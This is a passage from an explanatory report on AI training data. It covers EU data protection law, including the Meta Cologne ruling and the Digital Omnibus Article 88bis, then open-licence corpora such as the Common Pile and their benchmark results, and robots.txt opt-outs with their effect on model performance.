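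4. The developer does what it can to stop the data from spreading.

The limit to incidental collection follows from the court's reasoning. The court reduced Google's duties because Google could not know in advance what each page contained. A developer that deliberately scrapes a forum for cancer patients knows what it will find there, so that reason does not apply to it.

The fourth condition requires the developer to set precise criteria before scraping and to filter out sites that typically contain sensitive data. The developer must also delete any sensitive data it finds later, and delete data at a person's request if the request plausibly shows that the data is sensitive. It must test whether attackers can extract such data from the model, block the data in the output and keep monitoring the model after release.

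The comparison with a search engine is imperfect because Google can remove one link without changing the rest of its index, but a developer cannot easily remove information about one person's illness from a model's weights. Output filters hide the information without deleting it. The EDPB stresses that the judgment is not a general exemption and that each developer must show why it applies. If a court rejected the comparison, many developers would have no exception for the sensitive data that their filters miss.

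Threat detection can be a legitimate interest, so a safety team that builds a classifier for hateful messages should meet the first condition of the ordinary legitimate interest test. But messages that attack identifiable people for their religion or sexuality often reveal special category data, and the team collects them on purpose, so the doctrine of incidental collection would not apply. A developer that picked up the same messages by accident in a general crawl would be in a better legal position than a team that sought them out to train a filter. The team would need a different exception, such as the one for scientific research, which the EDPB covers in its Guidelines 1/2026.

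### Meta's public posts

The best-known court ruling on legitimate interest and AI training concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta planned in 2024 to train its models on European users' public posts, but paused in June at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises it because its European headquarters are in Dublin. Britain has broadly the same privacy law, yet its authorities soon accepted legitimate interest as a basis for the training. In the EU, the question went to the EDPB, which took months to issue its December 2024 opinion, and national regulators then had to interpret it. Arnal's *AI at Risk in the EU* blames this delay on how the EU implements the GDPR, not on the text of the regulation.

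In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI models on adults' public posts and comments. Users could object through an online form or make their posts private. The consumer advice centre of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. It argued that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest and that sensitive data in the posts required consent.

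The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the start date. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate purpose and found no less intrusive method that would work as well, since training needs large amounts of data that nobody can anonymise completely and reliably. In weighing the two sides, it relied partly on the EDPB's 2024 opinion. Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could also find, and had told users about the plan and given them ways to prevent the use of their data. It would also leave out direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. The court recognised that the posts would include sensitive data and information about children and people without accounts, but did not think this outweighed Meta's interest.

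The Cologne court relied on *GC and Others* to hold that the prohibition on processing sensitive data about third parties would take effect only when the person concerned asked for removal. A person would therefore have to find out that someone had written about her before the prohibition protected her. The EDPB's 2026 draft is stricter because it also expects developers to filter such data in advance.

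The court also considered the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest platforms, which requires consent before a company such as Meta combines a user's data from two of its services. The court found that training on both Facebook and Instagram posts did not count as combining, because Meta would not link an individual's data across the two services.

The decision came in urgent proceedings, rested on a preliminary assessment of the law, and does not bind courts elsewhere in Europe. It still matters for any consent-only rule because Meta, unlike most scrapers, had an account for nearly everyone whose posts it wanted and could have asked each of them for consent in the app. Far fewer people would probably have agreed than failed to object. Under the court's reasoning, being able to ask for consent does not oblige a developer to do so.

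### A rule that disappeared and came back

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. A new Article 88c would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, developers would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and people would have an unconditional right to object. A separate provision would allow some sensitive data to remain in AI systems if removing it took disproportionate effort.

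Business groups welcomed the proposal. EAIF (2026), an industry association, argued that legal uncertainty had been a direct factor in European companies' decisions to train models outside the EU. The think tank CERRE counted the article among three genuine gains from the package because it would remove uncertainty by confirming that consent is not the only basis for large-scale training (*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI*, 2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *The Digital Omnibus*, fearing that a specific rule for AI would create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable.

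The two EU data protection bodies, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, had supported the idea in February 2026, provided it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). The member states were more sceptical, and their second compromise text, dated 15 April, dropped Article 88c. The headline of Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* overstated the result, because deleting a proposal does not change existing law. Developers could still have relied on legitimate interest in its general form, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* pointed out that removing the article would preserve the position from before the Omnibus. By June, much of the Commission's reform had moved into recitals (non-binding explanatory passages) and future EDPB guidance, a shift that Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026)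 criticised.

Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and in September a leaked draft restored the rule as Article 88bis. Teachers' unions protested in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), and several governments objected. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that a special rule for AI would break with the GDPR's principle of not regulating particular technologies, while Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data. Other countries had pressed for an explicit right to object, and the Irish presidency added one in the last compromise.

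The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sets out what Article 88bis would do:

| Question | Article 88bis |
|---|---|
| Does a developer need consent? | No, it may rely on legitimate interest to develop or operate an AI system or model |
| Does the balancing test remain? | Yes, because it is part of legitimate interest |
| Can people object? | Yes, under the GDPR's existing Article 21, whatever legal ground the developer uses |
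| May training data include special category data? | Only incidentally, and the developer must delete what it finds or, if it cannot, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |

The last row resembles the EDPB's reading of *GC and Others*. If it were written into the GDPR, developers would not have to argue that a language model is like a search engine. It would not help a safety team that deliberately collects hateful messages.

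### The charge of expropriation

Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer whose complaints have led to several major privacy rulings, runs the campaign group noyb. In *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote, noyb called the decision a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argued that the text would automatically favour AI companies' commercial interests over people's rights, even for people who have never been their customers and for chats or posts that are decades old. It said most of the benefit would go to American companies that already hold huge amounts of data. It also said the new references to safeguards add nothing, because the same duties would apply without them.

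The usual reply is that the balancing test and the right to object remain. EAIF had made this argument about Article 88c in March, denying that the article created an exception for AI. Going by Cornelißen's description of the wording, the reply is mostly right. Article 88bis names a legal ground without declaring that every developer satisfies it, and a company that scraped voices without safeguards could still lose. European developers were also relying on legitimate interest before the Omnibus, and the Cologne court had approved Meta's use of it.

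The right to object is a weaker answer because Article 21 requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the organisation can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue. The Commission's version made the right unconditional, so the Council appears to have kept the rule for companies and reduced what people would get in return. Neither right helps much if someone does not know she is in the corpus or finds out after training. EDRi's fear of a presumption is also reasonable, since judges and regulators may hesitate to rule against an activity the legislature has singled out as a possible legitimate interest.

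*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council position. Germany objected mainly to parts of the package other than the AI rule, including the protection of trade secrets and the rules on cookies. That may explain why noyb lists Germany among the AI rule's supporters.

The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council and the Commission. Its two lead negotiators disagree, and in early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Ströbele Romero reported that Salla has also suggested bringing up European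 data in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies would at least have to pay for it. No further legislative step had followed the October vote by mid-November, and the GDPR's existing rules still apply.

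## Training on openly licensed text only: the Common Pile

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered about eight terabytes of text that anyone may legally reuse, and trained language models only on that text to see how much worse the models would perform. Their two largest models, called Comma, match similar models from 2023 and 2024 on factual knowledge and programming, but do clearly worse on common sense.

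### What counted as open

The team followed the Open Definition, a standard under which the rights holder must let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. Two Creative Commons licences meet it: CC BY, which requires users to name the author, and CC BY-SA, which also requires them to release adaptations on the same terms. Common software licences such as the MIT licence qualify too, but licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation do not. The team also accepted public domain works, which have no copyright because it expired, the owner gave it up or the law never granted it, as with documents by US federal employees.

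The licence label on a work is often wrong, for example because of "licence laundering", in which someone who does not own a work republishes it under an open licence. The team therefore used only sources where it was confident that the rights holder had chosen the licence. It left out OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers with unreliable licence records, and YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts. It also ignored licences on whole collections. FineWeb, a large corpus of web pages, has an open licence that covers the compilation but not the pages. The team also excluded text written by language models, since nobody has settled whether a developer can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

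Web pages needed the most checking. A program searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots, about half of those available, for Creative Commons markers. Many hits were false, such as pages that showed a Creative Commons photograph next to ordinary copyrighted text. Team members looked at the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept 537. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed over 470,000 hours of video.

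These checks also miss some open text. Many sites show their licence only as an image badge, which a text search cannot find, and some owners write contradictory notices that reserve all rights and grant a CC BY licence in the same line.

### Thirty sources, unevenly used

Most of the eight terabytes is computer code, but the team trained Comma on a very different mixture. In the table, "passes" is the number of times the main training mixture for one trillion tokens includes a source, so 0.25 means the team used a quarter of that source.

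| Source | Raw size (GB) | Share of raw corpus | After filtering (GB) | Passes | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repositories (The Stack v2) | 4,775 | 63% | 260 | 2 | 13.0% |
| US patents | 1,003 | 13% | 661 | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Wikis archived by volunteers | 438 | 5.8% | 14 | 4 | 1.4% |
| Creative Commons web pages | 260 | 3.4% | 58 | 6 | 8.7% |
| Open-access papers (peS2o) | 188 | 2.5% | 183 | 6 | 27.4% |
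| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 159 | 2.1% | 147 | 1 | 3.7% |
| StackExchange question sites | 104 | 1.4% | 90 | 6 | 13.5% |
| Wikipedia and its sister projects | 91 | 1.2% | 57 | 6 | 8.6% |
| Discussions on GitHub | 55 | 0.7% | 40 | 6 | 6.1% |
| The other 21 sources | 486 | 6.4% | 328 | 0.25 to 6 | 13.5% |

The other 21 sources include court decisions, old books, British parliamentary debates, open textbooks and a recipe site. Twenty news outlets publish under suitable licences, but even after six passes their articles made up only 0.04% of the training text.

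Filtering cut the corpus from 7.6 to 1.8 terabytes. The team removed non-English text, badly scanned pages, toxic passages and near-duplicates, and replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. Code shrank by 95% because the team kept only files that were in one of 15 languages or formats and that a classifier rated as educational or well documented.

To decide how much of each source to use, the team then trained a small model on each of the larger sources separately and found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality. Patents, the second-largest source, have an odd and repetitive style, so the team used only a quarter of them. It repeated the better sources up to six times.

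Kandpal and colleagues count about four bytes per token, so the filtered corpus holds roughly 460 billion tokens. The training mixture uses only a quarter of the patents and of three smaller sources, which leaves about 315 billion tokens of distinct text. Comma was therefore trained on its text a little over three times on average to reach one trillion tokens.

The team trained a second model on two trillion tokens by running the same mixture twice, which repeated some sources 16 times. The open textbooks, for example, went from eight passes (six in the main phase and two in a final phase on the best text) to 16.

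### The small comparison

The team compared the Common Pile with other corpora by training identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each. Three of the other corpora, KL3M, the Open License Corpus and Common Corpus, also aim to contain only open text. The Pile is an older mixture of 22 sources, many of them unlicensed, while OSCAR and FineWeb consist of unlicensed web pages.

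MMLU tests academic knowledge and ARC tests school science, both with multiple-choice questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday scene, and in PIQA it picks which of two ways of doing a practical task would work. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Corpus | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of 7 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
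| KL3M (open) | 26.3 | 31.8 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 36.2 |
| Open License Corpus (open) | 27.5 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| Common Corpus (open) | 27.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Common Pile, filtered and reweighted (open) | 29.5 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 40.8 |
| The Pile | 27.8 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| OSCAR | 27.6 | 35.4 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 40.9 |
| FineWeb | 29.1 | 38.0 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 43.7 |

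The Common Pile clearly beats the other open corpora. It matches FineWeb on the two knowledge tests and trails it by about eight points on HellaSwag and PIQA. The MMLU column means little, because guessing on its four-option questions would score about 25%.

The Common Pile did worse in a longer test. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (*open-sci-ref-0.02*, 2025) trained models of four sizes, up to 1.7 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens from each of nine corpora. At every size, the Common Pile mixture and the English part of Common Corpus scored below every curated corpus of mixed or unspecified licensing. That group appears to include the Pile, which the Common Pile had beaten in the shorter test. The researchers had no part in building either corpus, and their training runs were about ten times as long, so their ranking probably deserves more weight.

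### Comma against Llama

The two Comma models have 7 billion weights each. Kandpal and colleagues compared them with models of the same size and training length, including Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. They tested programming with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short exercises, and gave each model ten attempts per exercise. They also included Alibaba's Qwen3, which is slightly larger and was trained for far longer, to show what a modern budget achieves.

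| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | MMLU | ARC, harder part | HumanEval | MBPP | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPJ-INCITE | 1 | 27.8 | 42.8 | 11.1 | 15.9 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 48.6 |
| Llama 1 | 1 | 34.8 | 44.5 | 19.9 | 27.9 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 53.4 |
| StableLM | 1 | 45.2 | 50.8 | 23.1 | 32.0 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 54.0 |
| MPT | 1 | 30.2 | 46.5 | 27.3 | 33.2 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 54.3 |
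| OpenLLaMA | 1 | 40.3 | 44.5 | 27.6 | 33.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 54.5 |
| Comma | 1 | 42.4 | 52.8 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 | 28.2 | 45.2 | 18.2 | 27.5 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 26.1 | 28.5 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 55.8 |
| Comma | 2 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 41.5 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 77.0 | 57.2 | 94.5 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 71.3 |

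On average, both Comma models beat the Llama model with the same training length. The paper reports that the smaller Comma run beat its rivals on more than half of the tests, but that count excludes StableLM and OpenLLaMA. With all five rivals included, that run came first on 5 of 11 tests.

Comma's average also depends heavily on code. Without the two programming tests, the one-trillion-token Comma averages 58.9 against 59.9 for Llama 1, and the longer run averages 60.6 against 62.1 for Llama 2. Code repositories and GitHub discussions made up about 19% of Comma's training text, so its strength in programming is not surprising.

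Small differences in the table may be noise. When the team repeated the shorter run with slightly different settings, the score on the harder part of ARC ranged from 45.2 to 50.8, while the average hardly changed. The averages are about as good as Llama's, but the tests don't support a finer ranking.

### Why common sense lags

Comma's biggest gap is on HellaSwag, and more training does not seem to close it. Llama 1 scored 76.2 after one trillion tokens and Qwen3 scored 77.0 after 36 trillion, so models trained on ordinary web text learn this skill early. Doubling Comma's training to two trillion tokens raised its HellaSwag score by less than two points, leaving it 12 points behind Llama 2, but raised its MMLU score by more than seven points.

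Kandpal and colleagues point to earlier research showing that HellaSwag scores depend mostly on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages on hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the Common Pile. People rarely put an open licence on a post about repairing a bicycle or icing a cake. Scientists often openly license their papers because a funder or university requires it, programmers their code because free software has a long tradition, and wiki editors their text because the site requires it. The corpus is therefore biased towards writing by people who write for work or for a shared project.

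*The Common Pile v0.1*, a post by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that worked on the corpus, gives a different reason for the gap. FineWeb's creators started with a much larger pool, so they could keep only the best text. Filtering rates support this explanation. DCLM, another web corpus, kept about 1.25% of its tokens (3 trillion of 240 trillion), according to *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025). The Common Pile's filters kept about 57% of its non-code text.

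Both explanations are probably right, but they lead to different remedies. If the main problem is quality, the gap should narrow as the pool of open text grows. If the main problem is a lack of blogs and hobby pages, more scientific papers will not help, and someone would have to ask bloggers for permission. The second explanation fits the uneven gap better, since poor text would probably have lowered the knowledge scores too.

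### Other open corpora

The largest open corpus is Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes two trillion tokens of government documents, old books and newspapers, scientific papers, code, and material such as Wikipedia. An update had raised the total to 2.267 trillion by 2026, according to Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global*.

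Common Corpus covers many languages, while the Common Pile is almost entirely English. In the updated Common Corpus, eight languages have more than 10 billion tokens each: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Polish, Greek and Latin. Latin is on the list because libraries have scanned centuries of books whose copyright has expired. Hindi and Arabic are not, although each has hundreds of millions of speakers. An open-licence rule would favour languages with large archives and a long history of printing over languages that many people write online today.

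Old text also avoids most of the consent problem. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish printed before 1918, and treats consent as not applicable because the material contains no personal data. But models trained on such text reproduce the prejudices of its time.

Pleias trained its first models on Common Corpus in 2024. The launch announcement, quoted in Thought Shrapnel (2024), lists base models with 350 million, 1.2 billion and 3 billion weights and describes them as the first trained exclusively on open data. Langlais and colleagues tested the two smaller ones. The 1.2-billion model scored 0.797 on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 of similar size (0.799). On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story from two options, it scored 0.526 against Gemma's 0.594, and guessing would score 0.5. Like Comma, the model learned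 language well but was weak on everyday situations.

One project came closer to matching web corpora by loosening the definition of open. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combined 211 billion tokens of permissively licensed text, government web pages whose use it justifies partly as fair use, and a large amount of text written by models. A 1.7-billion-weight model trained on this mixture scored close to one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's most educational pages. Nezhurina and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found that the gap closed because of results on MMLU and one other test. Both tests seem to favor models trained on instructions and reasoning exercises, which MixtureVitae contains in large amounts. On the other nine tests, the FineWeb-Edu model still led by 0.64 to 0.59.

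MixtureVitae is also unusual in protecting people who appear in open text. Nguyen and colleagues removed English Wikipedia's biographies of living people so that models would memorise fewer facts about them.

None of these projects trained a model larger than Comma. In 2025, EleutherAI promised bigger versions of the Common Pile, but no successor to v0.1 seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### How much open text exists

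| Corpus or training run | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Common Pile after filtering | about 0.46 |
| Common Corpus, 2026 update | 2.27 |
| DCLM | about 3 |
| FineWeb | more than 18.5 |
| Large training runs documented by 2025 | 14 to 36 |

The FineWeb figure comes from *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). The range for large training runs comes from Langlais and colleagues and includes DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 and Qwen3. Developers of the strongest closed models do not publish their totals, which may well be higher.

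The two open corpora add up to about 2.7 trillion tokens, but they hold less unique text than that because both include Wikipedia, StackExchange and much of the same code. A developer limited to them would have to train on all of it at least 5 times to match the smallest of these runs and at least 13 times to match the largest. It would probably have to repeat the good text far more often, because Pleias's filtered version of Common Corpus had only about one trillion tokens.

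Training on repeated text can still improve a model. Comma's second trillion training tokens added almost no new text, and its average score still rose from 54.7 to 57.4. But Kandpal and colleagues expect diminishing returns at 16 passes, and Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that Common Corpus is large enough only for small models.

The supply of openly licensed text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile, measured in bytes, dates from 2020 or later. Nobody has tried to train a leading model on open text alone, so the loss in capability at that scale is unknown. The documented comparisons cover models with 7 billion weights or fewer, and their closest rivals date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3's lead over Comma is weak evidence about the effect of licensing, because Qwen3's training run was 18 to 36 times as long.

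### A licence is not consent to training

Open licences are deliberately broad. CC BY allows reuse in all media and formats, "whether now known or hereafter devised", which presumably includes AI training. EleutherAI relies on this wording because no widely used licence mentions AI. This is a strong legal argument, though Kandpal and colleagues accept that people who licensed their work may not have had AI training in mind. Authors also cannot revoke a Creative Commons licence, whereas people can withdraw consent under the GDPR and India's act.

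Some people whose writing is in the Common Pile never really chose its licence. StackExchange, which supplied more than 13% of Comma's training text, requires people to accept CC BY-SA in order to post. Consent obtained this way would probably not be valid under the US Senate bill. On GitHub, comments take on the licence of the project they discuss, so someone who reports a bug releases the report under a licence the project's owner chose.

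StackExchange also shows that a licence can still permit reuse after the publisher changes its mind about distributing the data. In July 2024 the company stopped publishing its regular data dumps to the Internet Archive. Kandpal and colleagues used copies that volunteers had uploaded in December, as the licence allowed. The people who wrote the answers had no say in the company's decision to stop or the team's decision to use the copies.

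Other licences come from people with no right to grant them. The team found and removed volunteer-run wikis that consisted of song lyrics under an open licence. Common Corpus is more exposed to this problem because it draws on OpenAlex and YouTube transcripts, two kinds of source that the Common Pile's team had rejected or checked by hand. Even genuine licences have conditions that developers struggle to meet. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that Wikipedia and most open-source code require attribution, and that some of Common Corpus's additional text came from models that may themselves have learned from unlicensed work. Developers can fairly easily name every author in a dataset, but working out which of them a particular answer drew on is still a research problem.

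Creative Commons accepts that its licences do not settle the matter. It says they govern AI training only where training needs copyright permission, so a developer covered by an exception can ignore them. In June 2025 it proposed a separate system, CC signals, that would let the holder of a collection state what it expects from AI developers in return, such as credit or a financial contribution. Developers would not have to seek permission. The signals are also meant mainly for organisations that look after large collections, so someone else could again make the decision for an individual author.

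The people described in open text have even less say in its use. The Common Pile contains 6.7 million American court cases, which name defendants, witnesses and victims. Judges' opinions have no copyright, so no rights holder could object, and nobody asked the people named in them. Its filters removed phone numbers and email addresses but not names or stories. If gardener58's forum had published its posts under CC BY, the filters would have kept both his neighbour's name and the mention of her heart tablets.

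## Honouring opt-outs: the Apertus models and the compliance gap

Some developers follow a weaker rule than open licensing, training on any public page unless its site has opted out of AI crawling. The strictest also delete pages they copied before the site opted out. Researchers in Switzerland have measured how much capability models lose under this rule, and a Swiss team then followed it to train a family of large models called Apertus.

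### What a robots.txt file can express

Site owners can use a robots.txt file to give instructions to specific crawlers. They need only two lines to ask GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay off a whole site, and they can still let Google's search crawler in everywhere. The file was originally meant to reduce server load, and it is a poor way to refuse consent to training.

A robots.txt file sets crawling rules for a whole site, and the people who publish there often cannot change it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 203 artists. Over 97% wanted a way to block crawlers from their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. It also examined 1,182 personal websites of American artists, most of them on a few hosting services. Among the most popular services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file. Squarespace offered a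 setting to disallow AI crawlers, which 17% of the artists hosted there had turned on.

To block a crawler, a site must also know its name. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that a site can block an unknown bot only by disallowing all bots, including search engines. Refusals are therefore uneven. Longpre and colleagues found that, among the largest sources of the C4 corpus, sites supplying 25.9% of the text blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while sites supplying only 4.1% blocked Meta's. Site owners were probably just less aware of Meta's crawlers, since they are unlikely to have objected to OpenAI six times as much.

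A robots.txt file applies only to future visits. Common Crawl obeys it on the day of the crawl and keeps what it copied earlier. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2023, the articles Common Crawl copied in 2016 are still in its archive and in the corpora developers built from it.

### How fast the web closed

Longpre and colleagues used archived robots.txt files to track these refusals from January 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in three large corpora came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%. In C4 it was just over 5% of all text, but more than 28% of the text from the most important sources. Nearly 45% of the text from large news sites was off limits, up from 3% a year earlier. The rise began soon after OpenAI and Google announced the names of their training crawlers, which allowed sites to block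 them by name.

These figures overstate what any one developer would lose, because a site counts as restricted if it blocks even one organisation. Liu and colleagues also estimated that the audit's software misread about 10% of robots.txt files, an error its creators have since corrected.

The audit also found that terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Most crawlers ignore these terms, which often contradict the same site's robots.txt.

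Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2–4% of all text would be closed to AI crawlers by April 2025. Restrictions then spread more slowly, at least among popular sites. Liu and colleagues tracked 40,455 of these sites until October 2024, when 12–14% of the very largest and 8–10% of the rest blocked at least one AI crawler. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, many after their owners signed licensing deals with OpenAI. For these publishers, robots.txt was partly a bargaining tool. According to *terms.txt* (2026), sites block GPTBot by name more often than any other AI crawler, but they also allow it most often.

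In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary and found an AI opt-out on 1.3% of them. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others. The 1.3% figure is probably too low, because Lawenda took the addresses from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block it. In a random sample of registered Slovak addresses, 4.3% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list.

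The Czech opt-out rate, 3.8%, was the highest of the five, and 78% of the Czech opt-outs came from one online shop platform, Shoptet. Around late August 2026, Shoptet began adding a refusal of AI training to its customers' files by default. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%, so one company's default more than quadrupled the rate within weeks. A much larger platform could have the same effect on the wider web.

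Opt-outs also change the quality of the remaining data. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025), as cited by Lawenda, found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

### Which crawlers obey

The main training crawlers mostly obey robots.txt. The 2024 preprint of *Somesite I Used To Crawl* reports a test on the researchers' own websites in which seven crawlers obeyed the file, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, read the file but ignored it. Twenty of 23 smaller third-party crawlers never fetched it.

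Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a larger test on a busy university website. They made its robots.txt file stricter every two weeks, until it disallowed almost all bots from the entire site. A bot that fully complied would then request only the robots.txt file, so they measured compliance as the share of a bot's requests that went to that file.

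| Bot | Share of requests that obeyed a full ban |
|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 3% |
| Browsers running without a screen, common among scrapers | 1% |

Applebot's result contradicts the other study, in which the bot obeyed. Some scrapers use the name of a well-known bot, which may explain part of the difference. Both experiments were small, and Kim and colleagues ran theirs on a single site, but their results for OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance agree.

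A refusal therefore stops the best-known training crawlers but not the many scrapers that hide their identity or never read the file. It also does not stop developers from using datasets that those scrapers collected.

### The data compliance gap

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much honouring opt-outs reduces a model's performance. They defined this data compliance gap as the difference in performance between two models that are identical except that one was trained without the opted-out pages.

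The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and removed every document that a robots.txt file blocked for at least one of 11 AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the corpus by 8%, slightly lowering the share of news and science pages and raising the share of personal blogs. They trained two models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on 100 billion tokens from the original corpus and one on 100 billion from the filtered corpus. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the text, to simulate every newspaper opting out.

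The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of the ten general tests. CommonsenseQA consists of everyday questions with five options, and Winogrande tests whether a model can identify which of two nouns a pronoun refers to.

| Test | Full corpus | Opt-outs removed | News removed too | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 | 25 |
| ARC, harder part | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 | about 25 |
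| HellaSwag | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 25 |
| PIQA | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 50 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 20 |
| Winogrande | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 50 |

The two models had almost the same average scores. Across all ten tests, the model trained without the opted-out pages averaged 42.8 and the model trained with them averaged 42.5. Winogrande accounts for this small lead, and without that test the averages are 41.1 and 41.4.

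This result is weaker than it looks. On several tests both models scored little better than guessing, so those tests could hardly have shown a loss. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, which memorise more, may have a larger gap. Both models also trained on the same amount of text. Filtering removed 8% of the corpus but left 4.5 trillion tokens, 45 times what each model used. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a different mixture of pages, and could not show what happens when text runs short.

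On a separate set of factual questions, the model trained without the opted-out pages did do worse on facts that Wikipedia presents in tables and lists, and on claims altered to mislead. Fan and colleagues suspect that the science and medical sites that had opted out contained many tables, and that newspapers help models recognise false claims. But removing the news publishers caused no drop on questions about politics or facts that had recently changed.

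Republication is probably one reason the gap is small. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times article. These made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the filtered one, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained after filtering. Blogs and other sites that had not opted out had copied or quoted the articles. The model could still learn much of what the newspaper had reported, so the newspaper's opt-out only partly worked. A rule that required the author's consent would cover the copies too.

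### Medical publishers

The researchers report in their abstract that excluding major publishers reduces performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. They tested this by adding such publishers' pages late in training rather than removing them. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out pages and continued training it for another 100 billion. One version used only the filtered corpus, while others also received opted-out pages from medical, news, or maths and science sites. The medical sites included WebMD, Healthline and the journals of the American Medical Association.

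Including the medical pages raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. News pages changed these scores by at most 0.2 points, and maths and science pages by at most 1.1.

The medical effect is probably real but small. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, adding medical pages did not help on PubMedQA (57.0 against 57.4). The medical group was also much larger, at about 10 billion tokens compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for maths and science, so part of its advantage may come from its size. Nine websites supplied all the medical text, which suggests a developer could recover much of the loss through a few agreements.

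### Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a training run of 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. They published the weights, the code and the scripts that rebuild the training data.

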